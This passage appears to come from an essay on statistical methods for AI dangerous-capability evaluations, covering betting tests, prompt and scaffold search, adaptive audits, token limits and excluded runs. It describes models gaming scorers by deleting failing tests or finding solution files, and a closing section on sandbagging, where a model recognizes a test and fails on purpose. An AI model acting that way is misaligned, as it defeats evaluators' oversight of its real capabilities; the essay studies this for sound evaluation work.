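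Kaur's calculation treats all trials as independent, but benchmark prompts often aren't. If prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 274 independent ones. Readers can rarely check these calculations. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

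### A clean result against a single success

Kaur shows that one observed harm outweighs a clean result only when the harm is rare. With 520 prompts, the two carry equal weight when the elevated rate is about 0.13%. At 0.01%, a single harm carries 26 times as much evidence as a clean result, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. At 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much as the harm.

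A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate. A clean result is even stronger evidence for the lower rate. One harmful output favors the elevated rate, and a clean result outweighs it, only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

The same happens in the running example if the evaluator compares 10% with 5%. With 6 or fewer runs, one success is stronger evidence for 10% than a clean result would be for 5%. With 7 to 13 runs, the clean result is stronger evidence. With 14 or more runs, a single success in total favors 5%. An evaluator who sees one success in 50 runs should become more confident that the rate is below 10%.

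A single success does settle the separate question of whether the model can do the task at all. Kaur notes that a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that it can, limited only by the chance of a scoring mistake, while finding no harmful output is almost no evidence that it can't. If one successful attack would be a catastrophe, the decision may depend on whether the model can succeed at all, in which case a 10% threshold is too high.

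### Failures that a capable model would not have

Failures are weak evidence against a 10% success rate because a model with that rate fails most of the time. They are much stronger evidence against reliable success. Five straight failures exclude a 50% success rate at the 5% level, and two exclude a 90% rate.

Kaur makes the same point about skilled red teamers. If a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Matching that with a fixed set of prompts with a harm rate of 0.1% would take about 4,400 clean trials. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the attackers choose each prompt after seeing the responses to the earlier ones.

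To learn how often a capable model would succeed, evaluators need to run the same test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. AISI now has one for its hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that neither model failed a completed run on this range, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded. The older model's failures therefore can't be due to an impossible task, and even a few of them make it very unlikely that the model is as reliable as its successors. Excluding a 10% success rate would still take 29 failures in a row. A positive control also can't show whether a model recognized the test and failed on purpose. Kaur warns that such failures are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

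## Changing the prompts or tools between runs

A string of failures supports a claim about one fixed configuration, but evaluators rarely stick to one. They read the transcripts of failed runs, rewrite the prompt, add a tool or raise the token limit, and try again. Such changes can matter far more than repetition. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* cites a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of memory error). With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt each.

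Once the prompts or tools change, the runs no longer share one success rate, so there is no single quantity for ordinary p-values and confidence intervals to be about. Betting tests still control the error rate, but they support positive claims much better than negative ones.

### One bet across many configurations

In the bet on success described earlier, each run multiplies the bettor's wealth by a factor that averages at most 1 if the configuration used has a success rate of 10% or less. So if every configuration is at or below 10%, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%, even when the configuration changes between runs. This holds as long as the evaluator chooses the configuration and the stake before each run and counts every run.

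Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, prove this for a fixed list of options, called arms. The choice of arm may depend on all earlier results, and they conclude that this freedom adds no real difficulty to controlling the error rate.

The argument still works when evaluators invent new configurations as they go, which they usually do. A bettor who stops as soon as the evaluator first uses a configuration above 10% makes bets only at fair or unfavorable odds, and so has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20. Once the evaluator has used such a configuration, the claim that some configuration was above 10% is true, so making it can't be an error.

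Suppose an evaluator uses L = 2 and improves the configuration twice.

| Configuration | Successes in 10 runs | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0 | 0.107 | $0.11 |
| With a debugger | 2 | 1.32 | $0.14 |
| With a debugger and a planning scaffold | 6 | 197 | $27.88 |

The evaluator can now claim that at least one of the three configurations has a success rate above 10%. Because of the early failures, the bets on the last configuration had to multiply the remaining money by 142 instead of 20. An evaluator who expects little from an untested prompt can stake less on it, or nothing, as long as they decide before the run.

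Leaving out runs because they failed invalidates the test. An evaluator might dismiss a failed first run with a new prompt as a check of the setup. Suppose they try 50 prompts once each, all with a true success rate of 10%, and leave out the failures. Any three successes then look like three in a row and turn $1 into $21.95. The chance of at least three successes is 89%. Trial runs are harmless if the evaluator labels them as such beforehand and leaves them out whatever the result.

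Sandoval and colleagues also look for the best way to choose the next arm. Their algorithm favors the arm that could plausibly make money fastest given what is still uncertain, so it returns to arms it has hardly tried. In the long run, the bettor's wealth grows as fast as if they had known the best arm from the start. An evaluation of 50 runs may be too short for that result to apply, but the guarantee on the error rate holds however the evaluator chooses the next prompt, even on a hunch.

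### What a rejection shows

The two possible bets across configurations lead to very different conclusions.

| Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Every configuration used was at or below 10% | Some configuration used was above 10% | Positive claim |
| Every configuration used was at or above 10% | Some configuration used was below 10% | None |

One configuration in which the model succeeds is enough to support the positive claim, since an attacker can use that one and ignore the rest. But failure in a single configuration doesn't support the negative claim, because it is easy to make a model fail. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of runs when it can use a command line and never succeeds without one. If an evaluator takes the command line away and bets on failure with L = −1, $1 grows to $21.11 after 32 runs. The evaluator can correctly conclude that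 the success rate was below 10% in some configuration, but not whether the model is dangerous.

To claim that the model's success rate is below 10% in every configuration they tested, evaluators need enough evidence for each configuration separately. As with types of task, each test can use the full 5% error rate, because evaluators make the claim only if every test supports it. But ten configurations require at least 290 runs, even if the model fails every one.

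Spreading 29 runs over 29 configurations doesn't have the same effect. If 28 of them never succeed and one succeeds 90% of the time, all 29 runs still fail in one evaluation out of ten.

### "The model did it once"

An evaluator who claims only that the model has done the task at least once doesn't need to test a success rate. The evaluator can try any number of configurations, stop at the first success and make the claim without correcting for optional stopping, because a real success makes the claim true however many attempts it took.

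Changing the prompts or tools between runs can give a flawed scoring system more chances to record a false success. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, lists ways in which models score without solving the task, such as looking up the answers online, deleting a failing test or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Before claiming that a model did something once, an evaluator should read the transcript of that run.

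A claim about the threshold needs more than one success. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview each completed AISI's corporate network range in 3 of 10 attempts. One success was enough to show that each model could carry out the whole attack. But 3 successes in 10 attempts don't settle whether a model's success rate is above the 10% threshold, and neither does the newer version's result on the industrial range.

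### Why the best configuration looks better than it is

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has the same true success rate of 10%. The most successful prompt will average 3.0 successes in its ten runs by chance, an apparent rate of 30%. In 23% of such evaluations, at least one prompt will succeed four or more times, a result that would have a p-value of 1.3% if that prompt were the only one tested.

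The remedy is to choose a configuration, freeze it and test it on new runs that weren't used to choose it. In those runs, the lucky prompt succeeds 10% of the time on average. The evaluator can use an ordinary test with a fixed number of runs or start a new bet with a new dollar, and either method keeps its usual error rate.

These confirmation runs are unnecessary if the evaluator only wants to claim that some configuration was above 10%, because a single bet that includes every run already accounts for the search. They matter when the evaluator wants to estimate a success rate, since the 60% in the debugger example is probably too high. They also help to establish which configuration works. An evaluator could do this without fresh runs by giving each of three planned configurations its own dollar and requiring $60 instead of $20. The planning scaffold would pass, since it multiplied its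 money by 197.

If a prompt fits the test tasks too closely, for example because it includes a hint that helps only on those tasks, new runs on them will still give an inflated score. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on items that don't count toward the final score, and calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 2 to 5 items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Evaluators should also record every setting they tried, including the ones they rejected.

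The guide describes these percentages as only a starting point, and they can leave too few tasks for a threshold claim. A benchmark of 50 tasks would leave 10 to 15 for the final evaluation, but a negative claim about the wider population of tasks requires at least 29 different tasks, all failed. At 20–30%, that means a benchmark of roughly 100 to 145 tasks. An evaluator with a threshold in mind should decide the size of the final set first and tune on the remaining tasks. A cyber range is a single long task that can't be split this way, so fresh runs are the only safeguard.

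Freezing the best configuration is less reliable for negative claims, because a short comparison may miss the strongest one. Suppose nine prompts succeed 5% of the time and one succeeds 30% of the time, and the evaluator runs each five times. The strong prompt will have more successes than every other prompt only 45% of the time. If the evaluator freezes one of the others, a long series of fresh runs, nearly all failures, will accurately estimate that prompt's 5% rate but not the 30% rate possible with the strong prompt.

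### An audit with two opposed hypotheses

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest treatment of this kind of search. (This Zhou is not the first author of *CELEUS*.) The auditor in the paper looks for failure modes rather than dangerous capabilities. A failure mode is a subgroup of inputs on which an AI system's accuracy falls below a target q. The auditor chooses each new test case after seeing the earlier results.

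They set up two null hypotheses. The model's null is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's null is that at some run within a budget of m runs, the auditor will start picking only subgroups that are failure modes. Rejecting the model's null shows that the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's null means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The method carries over to capabilities if a wrong answer becomes a successful run.

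| In the audit | In a capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Subgroup of inputs | Configuration |
| Failure mode | Configuration with a success rate above 10% |
| Model's null | No configuration is above 10% |
| Auditor's null | By run m at the latest, the evaluator has settled on configurations above 10% |
| Failing the audit | Some configuration is above 10% |
| Passing the audit | Some configuration used from run m onward was at or below 10% |

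The last row is the weak statement given earlier, which any useless prompt can make true, so passing such an audit does not establish the negative claim.

The translation is also imperfect because a failure mode has to cover a minimum share of all inputs (5% in the experiments), and configurations have no natural share. An evaluator could consider only configurations that attackers would find in at least 5% of their attempts, but once somebody publishes a rare prompt that works, everyone can copy it.

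### Bets that allow for a late discovery

Zhou and colleagues test the model's null hypothesis with four e-processes. The simplest is Wald's likelihood ratio with a fixed alternative. A more flexible version estimates the alternative from earlier results. Both lose value while the auditor is still searching, so each has a variant for late discoveries that splits the initial value of 1 among many possible starting points. The share for run 41, for example, stays fixed until run 41, so earlier losses don't reduce it.

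In the running example, suppose the first 40 runs all fail and the evaluator then finds a configuration that succeeds 40% of the time. With L = 2, a bettor who starts betting with this configuration needs about 11 runs to reach $20. A bettor who has bet since the first run has almost nothing left after the 40 failures and needs about 43 more runs. A bettor who sets aside one cent to start betting at each of the first 100 runs needs about 20 more.

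### Why an audit can't pass early

An auditor may find a failure mode at any time, so a system can fail the audit after a few runs. To pass, the system needs the test to reject the auditor's null, and Zhou and colleagues prove, just by comparing two audits, that no anytime-valid test can usefully do so before run m.

Suppose m is 40. In one audit, the auditor picks harmless subgroups throughout. In the other, the auditor picks the same subgroups for the first 39 runs, then finds a failure mode at run 40 and stays with it. The first 39 results have the same distribution in both audits, so any rule is equally likely to pass the system before run 40 in each. Passing is an error in the second audit, so the rule can pass the system before run 40 at most 5% of the time. The same limit therefore applies in the first audit, where the rule does no better than one that ignores the results and passes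 5% of systems at random.

The test of the auditor's null therefore uses only the runs from m onward. In the running example, with a budget of 40 and a bet on failure with L = −1, the earliest possible pass is at run 71, after 32 straight failures starting at run 40.

Each test can use the full 5% because the two null hypotheses can't both be true. If no failure mode exists, the auditor can't settle on one. But both hypotheses are false when a failure mode exists and the auditor misses it, and the system can then pass the audit despite the flaw.

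Choosing the budget is a judgement about how thoroughly to search. Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger budget when the stakes are high. If the aim is to protect typical users, they suggest the number of cases such a user might try. For a dangerous capability, the number of attempts a determined attacker could make is the more natural choice, and it may be much larger.

### The GPQA experiment

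Zhou and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They simulated the answers rather than running a model, drawing each result at random using a probability of a correct answer set for each type of question. The target accuracy was 85%. Accuracy in biology and physics always met the target, while accuracy in chemistry fell in three of the four settings. The table's last column converts each accuracy into the rate of wrong answers, which corresponds to a capability's success rate with a threshold of 15%.

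| Weakness in chemistry | Accuracy | Equivalent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 25–40% | 60–75% |
| Medium | 50–75% | 25–50% |
| Small | 60–77% | 23–40% |
| None | 92–96% | 4–8% |

Each audit had a budget m of 40 and could check at most 250 questions. Every setting was run 100 times. One auditor sampled evenly from all subjects and levels. Another chose where to sample based on 30 extra questions. A third, adaptive auditor retrained a small neural network after every result to predict which questions the system would get wrong. The fourth, the oracle, was given the weak subgroup from the start.

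The adaptive auditor found the weakness far more often than the two auditors with fixed plans. The most powerful of its four e-processes estimated the alternative from earlier results and allowed for a late discovery. The oracle sometimes needed only 15 to 25 questions. When chemistry had no weakness, every method passed the system at a high rate, and the better auditors needed more questions to do so. Budgets of 10 and 70 gave similar results.

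Zhou and colleagues ran a second experiment on real errors, made by a language model that had extracted 28 categories of information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The model's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the same e-process again worked best for it.

Both experiments suited an adaptive search because the auditor could learn from similar questions and the weaknesses were large. In a capability evaluation, though, a scaffold that works may look much like several that don't. Even after the evaluator finds a configuration with a true rate of 15%, it takes hundreds of runs to distinguish that rate from a 10% threshold.

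### Weak auditors

The auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weakness in chemistry. A pass meant only that this auditor had not settled on a failure mode, so these passes were not statistical errors. But a reader could easily take them as proof that the system had no failure modes. Zhou and colleagues warn against general claims of robustness when the auditor is weak, and repeat other researchers' concern that poorly designed red teaming may amount to "security theater".

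Passing an audit provably means what people want it to mean if the auditor is sure to eventually find any failure mode that exists, and if the budget grows without limit. Several search strategies meet the first condition for subgroups of a known population, but elicitation has no comparable strategy. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's full ability.

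A developer can exploit this weakness by searching badly, without breaking any statistical rule. The search therefore needs a justification separate from the test.

### How much elicitation is enough

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind see no clear point at which evaluators should stop making changes, because some further change can always improve a model's performance. They think requiring evaluators to try harder than anyone who might misuse the model is probably too conservative, and they leave open what the standard should be.

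In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart take the stricter view that evaluators can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They consider this achievable against amateurs, especially if evaluators can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. It is much harder against a state, and evaluators lose most of their advantage if the weights leak. The stricter view seems right for a model with open weights, since attackers can keep searching for years after the evaluation ends. A developer that can monitor use and withdraw access can more reasonably accept a less exhaustive search.

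Developers' own rules tend to be vague on this point. One framework matches the resources for elicitation to those of the relevant attackers and lists methods such as fine-tuning and multi-agent setups. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives it 75% on this criterion, but objects that the developer doesn't specify what resources it assumes attackers have.

Many evaluators stop when further changes no longer help much. This is reasonable, but the plateau may come from the evaluation's own limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a limit on turns or time can make performance level off even when more computation would help. On AISI's corporate network range, for example, no model that AISI tested succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who compared budgets of 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would have seen no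 successes and might have concluded that more tokens would not help. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computation still lets models solve harder tasks.

### Inability arguments

A developer that wants to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model lacks a dangerous capability needs both test results and an argument that the search for the capability was good enough. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out in full a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks, published by AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.

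The template breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The developer first identifies the easiest ways the model could help an attacker, such as by helping someone without technical training find flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for those abilities and shows that the model scores below a threshold on them. A threshold test like the one in the running example belongs in this last step.

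The claim that evaluators did not under-elicit the model is separate from the test result. Goemans and colleagues divide this claim into two parts, one about insufficient effort and one about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. The effort they require depends on the attacker. For a sophisticated attacker, evaluators should improve prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning on a development set until trivial failures have disappeared and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they should stop only when they know of no method that would predictably bring a large improvement. Independent reviewers should then read the report and the transcripts.

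The template also lists "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. Some people who find better methods have an incentive to keep them secret, and a state may have private fine-tuning data that the evaluators lack. More runs can't rule out either possibility. Goemans and colleagues instead propose conservative thresholds, so that a moderate improvement after release doesn't make the model dangerous.

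A margin of this kind requires many more runs. If a success rate of 10% is dangerous and the evaluator wants to allow for a fivefold improvement, they have to show that the rate is below 2%, which takes 149 consecutive failures instead of 29. Allowing for an improvement as large as Project Naptime's, from 5% to 71%, takes about 420 failures. Even that margin assumes that a new scaffold multiplies the success rate by a limited factor, and a model that always fails because it lacks one tool may succeed most of the time once it has that tool. Testing the model on easier tasks that the dangerous one depends on may give a better margin, since a model that can't do those in any configuration is probably further from the threshold.

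AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* recommends placing less confidence in an inability argument as results approach the threshold, because doubts about elicitation, the tasks and the threshold matter more there. *Safety Cases* expects these arguments to become hard to sustain as models improve, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. This has already happened in cybersecurity with OpenAI's Astra, which met the company's Critical threshold. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, and better elicitation shows how strong those safeguards must be.

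## What counts as a run

Every method so far counts runs, and its error rate depends on what the evaluator counts. Betting tests ask for the least. The bet behind the positive claim is fair if, whenever the null hypothesis is true,

P(run n succeeds | results of runs 1 to n − 1) ≤ 10%, for every n.

For the negative claim, the same probability has to be at least 10%. Ordinary tests assume independent runs with one fixed success rate, and such runs satisfy this condition. But a success rate that only averages 10% over a set of tasks may not satisfy it, as in the earlier example of 50 tasks run in order.

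### Repeated runs on a few tasks

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a model always solves one and never solves the other nine. Its success rate is exactly 10%, so the positive and negative claims are both false. An evaluator runs the tasks in random order but finishes all repeats of each task before starting the next.

With L = 2, three straight successes are enough for a positive claim. The solvable task comes first 10% of the time, so three repeats per task produce false positive claims at twice the stated 5% rate. More repeats raise that rate further. The table also includes the bet on failure, with L = −1.

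| Runs per task | False positive claim | False negative claim |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |

With ten runs per task, every evaluation ends in a false claim. If the solvable task is among the first four, the bet on success reaches $20. If it comes later, the bet on failure has already won after 32 straight failures. The odds are wrong because once the solvable task has succeeded, its next run is certain to succeed, but a bet on success still pays nine to one.

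If the claim is only about these ten tasks, the evaluator can draw a task at random for every run, or shuffle the planned runs and adjust the odds for sampling without replacement. AISI calls random task order the main practical requirement for using optstop. Pilditch notes that Inspect leaves shuffling off by default, so evaluators have to turn it on.

If the claim is about a wider population of tasks, random order is not enough, because more runs can't make up for a small sample of tasks. If the model can solve 10% of the tasks in that population, a random sample of ten contains no solvable tasks 35% of the time and at least two 26% of the time.

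Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, discusses a benchmark that tests whether models can read price charts. Results for charts from the same asset and period may depend on each other, and Wang states that shuffling them does not make a betting test valid. The evaluator has to bet on one score per group of related charts.

For a capability benchmark, each task counts as one observation with one score. If a model solves a task in 2 of 5 runs, the task's score is 0.4, and the bettor makes a single bet on it. The always-solved task multiplies wealth by 2.8 only once, however often the evaluator repeats it. Repeats make each score less noisy but don't add observations, so an evaluator with runs to spare would usually learn more from new tasks.

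Another remedy is to bet on whole blocks. If a block is one pass through all ten tasks, the model scores exactly 10% on every pass, and wealth stays at $1. If the model could always solve two of the tasks, each pass would score 20%. With L = 2, wealth would grow by a factor of 1.2 per pass, and the positive claim would take 17 passes, or 170 runs. But averages over ten runs vary less than single runs, so the bettor can place larger bets, and with L = 8 the claim would take six passes.

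None of this applies to a claim about a single cyber range, as long as every run starts from a clean copy. Otherwise, one success may make the next one easier. Suppose a model has a 10% success rate on a fresh range, but its first success leaves a back door that makes every later run succeed. An evaluator who bets with L = 2 would then make a false positive claim within 50 runs 98% of the time. Notes or memory carried over between runs can have the same effect.

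### Runs that have not finished

Evaluators often start many runs at once to save time. If successes and failures take different amounts of time, the runs that finish first are not a fair sample.

Suppose an evaluator starts 50 runs of a model. Each run has a 10% chance of succeeding after 10 hours, a 30% chance of giving up after 10 hours, and a 60% chance of continuing until it fails at a 40-hour limit. Just after hour 10, the evaluator will see about 5 successes and 15 failures, an apparent success rate of 25%, with a p-value of 4.3% against the true rate of 10%. If exactly 20 runs have finished by then, there is a 59% chance that at least 5 of them are successes and the evaluator makes a false positive claim, despite having looked only once. By hour 40, the expected result is 5 successes in 50 runs.

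Checking results early can also make a model seem weaker than it is. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model's fastest run on AISI's hardest range took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median. An evaluator who checked at five hours would have seen no successes from a model that went on to succeed every time. If a weaker model gave up quickly in its failed runs, early checks would make it seem even weaker.

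The simplest solution is to look only at complete batches. The evaluator starts ten runs, waits for all ten to end, counts them and then decides whether to start ten more. This can leave machines idle while the slowest run finishes. To avoid that, the evaluator can count the runs in the order they started, so that run 8 doesn't count until runs 1 to 7 have ended. Ville's inequality covers every point in this sequence. Seeing run 8 succeed early therefore does no harm, provided it doesn't change the bets on runs 1 to 7 or lead the evaluator to cancel one of them.

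If time runs out with some runs unfinished, the cautious choice is to count them as failures when testing the positive claim and as successes when testing the negative claim. This has little effect on the positive claim if most runs have finished, but it can make the negative claim much harder to support, because with L = −1 a single success raises the number of runs needed from 32 to 57.

The evaluator could also estimate the success rate for a limit of 10 hours instead of 40. At hour 10, the outcome under that limit is known for all 50 runs, and about 5 have succeeded, so the estimate is unbiased.

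### Token limits

A success rate also applies only to the token budget at which it was measured, so a run that ends at its token limit counts as a failure only at that budget.

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures how much this matters. The researchers gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They ran each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five times without it. The table shows the average gain over the usual limit, or over the highest limit in common use.

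| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

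The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. Gains on the software benchmarks were small, partly because their usual token limits are already high. Extra tokens hardly helped on HealthBench, even though its usual limit is tiny.

Hacking tasks showed some of the clearest signs that the token limits were too low. On AISI's suite of 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that about 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million. AISI also estimated the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For one recent model, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first.

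GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. A limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of the model's 12 successes into failures, unless it had used fewer tokens under the tighter limit.

Evaluators often choose the limit by raising it until the score levels off. METR (2026) points out that this gives no well-defined result if the score never levels off. Reaching the limit also doesn't prove that it was too low. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly used up its tokens on a set of hacking tasks, but simulated larger budgets barely improved its success rate. It seems to have spent the extra tokens without getting closer to a solution.

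An evaluator can get results for many budgets from the same runs by setting a high token limit and recording when each success happens. If the model works the same way whatever its limit, a success within 10 million tokens is also a success within 50 million. A positive claim at one budget therefore holds at every larger budget, and a negative claim holds at every smaller one. It makes sense to test negative claims at the largest budget a plausible attacker could afford.

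The drawback of larger token budgets is that they allow fewer runs. In its April evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI also reported results for three older models on its corporate network range, with an average of 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. None of the three completed the range. Fifteen failures put a model's success rate below 18% at the smaller budget, but five failures only put it below 45% at the larger one.

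The number of answers a model may submit also affects what a run measures. In the AISI study of token limits, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack worked, so retries with feedback are realistic for a cyber range. They are less realistic for a task such as planning an experiment, where checking each answer could take weeks.

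### Agents that give up early

A large budget makes no difference if the agent stops before using it. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested two open-weight models on 41 tasks that involved exploiting known software flaws. In over 90% of each model's runs, the agent stopped on its own with budget left.

In other runs, the researchers told the agent to continue whenever it stopped. The average score, out of 16, rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for one model and from 3.0 to 5.4 for the other. Most of the improvement came early, and long continuations added little. But many of the original failures came from agents that stopped too soon, so the original scores understated what the models could do.

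Whether a run ends when the agent stops is part of the configuration, and the evaluator should decide it before the first run. Continuing every stopped run up to the same limit is fine, but continuing only the runs that looked promising mixes two procedures and makes the success rate depend on the evaluator's judgement.

### Excluded runs

AISI reported in December 2026 that both Astra models had solved Zero Energy "in every completed run". Mathur explains that GPT-6 Astra started 12 runs, but an unrelated infrastructure problem cut one short. AISI left that run out, so the model's result was 11 out of 11.

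Excluding the run doesn't affect the positive claim here. Even if the missing run counts as a failure, a model with a 10% success rate would succeed in at least 11 of 12 runs only about once in nine billion evaluations. An excluded run matters much more for a negative claim. Twenty-nine failures with no successes are enough to support the claim that a model's success rate is below 10%, but if the evaluator excluded one run and cautiously counts it as a success, an ordinary test needs 46 runs.

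An infrastructure problem unrelated to the model can still bias the results, because it is more likely to affect long runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 12% of runs, and its successes take 40 hours while its failures take 10. If every run has a 1% chance of crashing each hour, 33% of the would-be successes crash, but only 10% of the would-be failures do. The success rate among completed runs is then 9.2%, so a large enough evaluation would support a negative claim that is false.

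Restarting the crashed runs doesn't fix this, because the replacements are subject to the same selection. The AISI study of token limits reran any run in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes. That is harmless if the delays are technical faults, but it can bias the results if they happen mainly when a model is reasoning at length about a difficult step.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure failures as obstacles unrelated to the capability under test, and suggests that people can clear them by hand when there are few runs. Doing so gives a better picture of what the model can do, but the evaluator should help in every run that meets such an obstacle, not just in those that are going well. If refusals count as failures, a low success rate may show only that the safeguards worked. Evaluators can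 also avoid refusals by testing a version of the model without safeguards, as AISI did on Zero Energy.

Evaluators should write down the grounds for excluding a run before they start, and someone who doesn't know the outcome should apply them. The report should give the number of runs started and the number completed, so that readers can work out the worst case.

### Setup errors

The setup error on Zero Energy was a misconfigured router. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the external-facing systems, which an attacker would normally have to do. The models still had no login credentials.

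GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are sound evidence about that easier task. They don't show how often the model would succeed from outside, and no statistical correction can recover that rate, because none of the runs started there. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

An error that makes a task easier weakens positive claims about the intended task but strengthens negative ones, since a model that fails the easier version would probably fail the intended one. An error that makes it harder, such as a broken tool or a missing file, has the reverse effect. Other conditions on Zero Energy also made the attack easier. The range had automated protection on its machines but no human defenders, and one of Windows' security features was off because it worked badly in the simulation. However, AISI expects that better scaffolding or a larger budget could improve the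 results. The success rate applies only to these conditions, and using it with a threshold meant for real companies would require a separate argument connecting it to attacks on them.

### Scoring errors

If a scoring program sometimes gives the wrong answer, the evaluator measures the rate of scored successes, not real ones. Let p be the true success rate, f the share of real failures scored as successes, and m the share of real successes scored as failures. The observed rate tends towards

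p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

A model with a true rate of 8% appears to have a rate of 10.8% if f is 3%. A model with a true rate of 12% appears to have a rate of 9.6% if m is 20%. More runs make the evaluator more confident in these wrong figures.

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists bugs as one limitation of pass rates, because agent evaluations depend on many pieces of software. Evaluators can catch false successes by reading the transcripts of successful runs, but they also need to read failed runs to find false failures. If they check only surprising results, they will correct errors in only one direction.

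The evaluator can allow for unavoidable errors by moving the null hypothesis. When f is at most 3%, a model with a true rate of 10% or less has an observed rate of at most 12.7%, so the positive claim should use 12.7% instead of 10%. When m is at most 20%, the negative claim should use 8%, which raises the number of straight failures needed from 29 to 36. The limits on f and m also need evidence. Showing at the 5% level that f is below 3% would require the scoring program to judge 99 known failures without a mistake.

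### Models that change during testing

A developer may update a model while an outside team is still testing it. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on the corporate network range, and one succeeded 3 times and the other 6. Someone who didn't know there were two versions would have combined the results into 9 successes in 20 runs, a rate of 45% that may not be the true rate for either version.

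The results alone would not have revealed the change. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes in total, the second would have six or more of those successes 18% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to record the exact version used for each run, and developers need to tell them when it changes. If the model did change, the evaluator is in the same position as after a change of prompt.

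### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging violates the condition for negative claims. The bet on failure is fair only if a model that could succeed at least 10% of the time does so when tested. If the model recognizes the test and fails on purpose, the bettor wins every time, regardless of what the model can do.

Repeating a task can't show whether a model that always fails is unable to do it or is sandbagging (failing on purpose), because the same hidden fact determines every result. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can't do a task, a 49% chance that it can and would succeed in half its runs, and a 1% chance that it can but will always fail on purpose. After 29 straight failures, the probability of the second possibility is close to zero. The probability of sandbagging has risen to about 2%, and it will still be about 2% after 2,900 failures. To reduce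 it, the evaluator needs evidence that a sandbagging model would be unlikely to produce, perhaps from the model's transcripts or its performance after fine-tuning.

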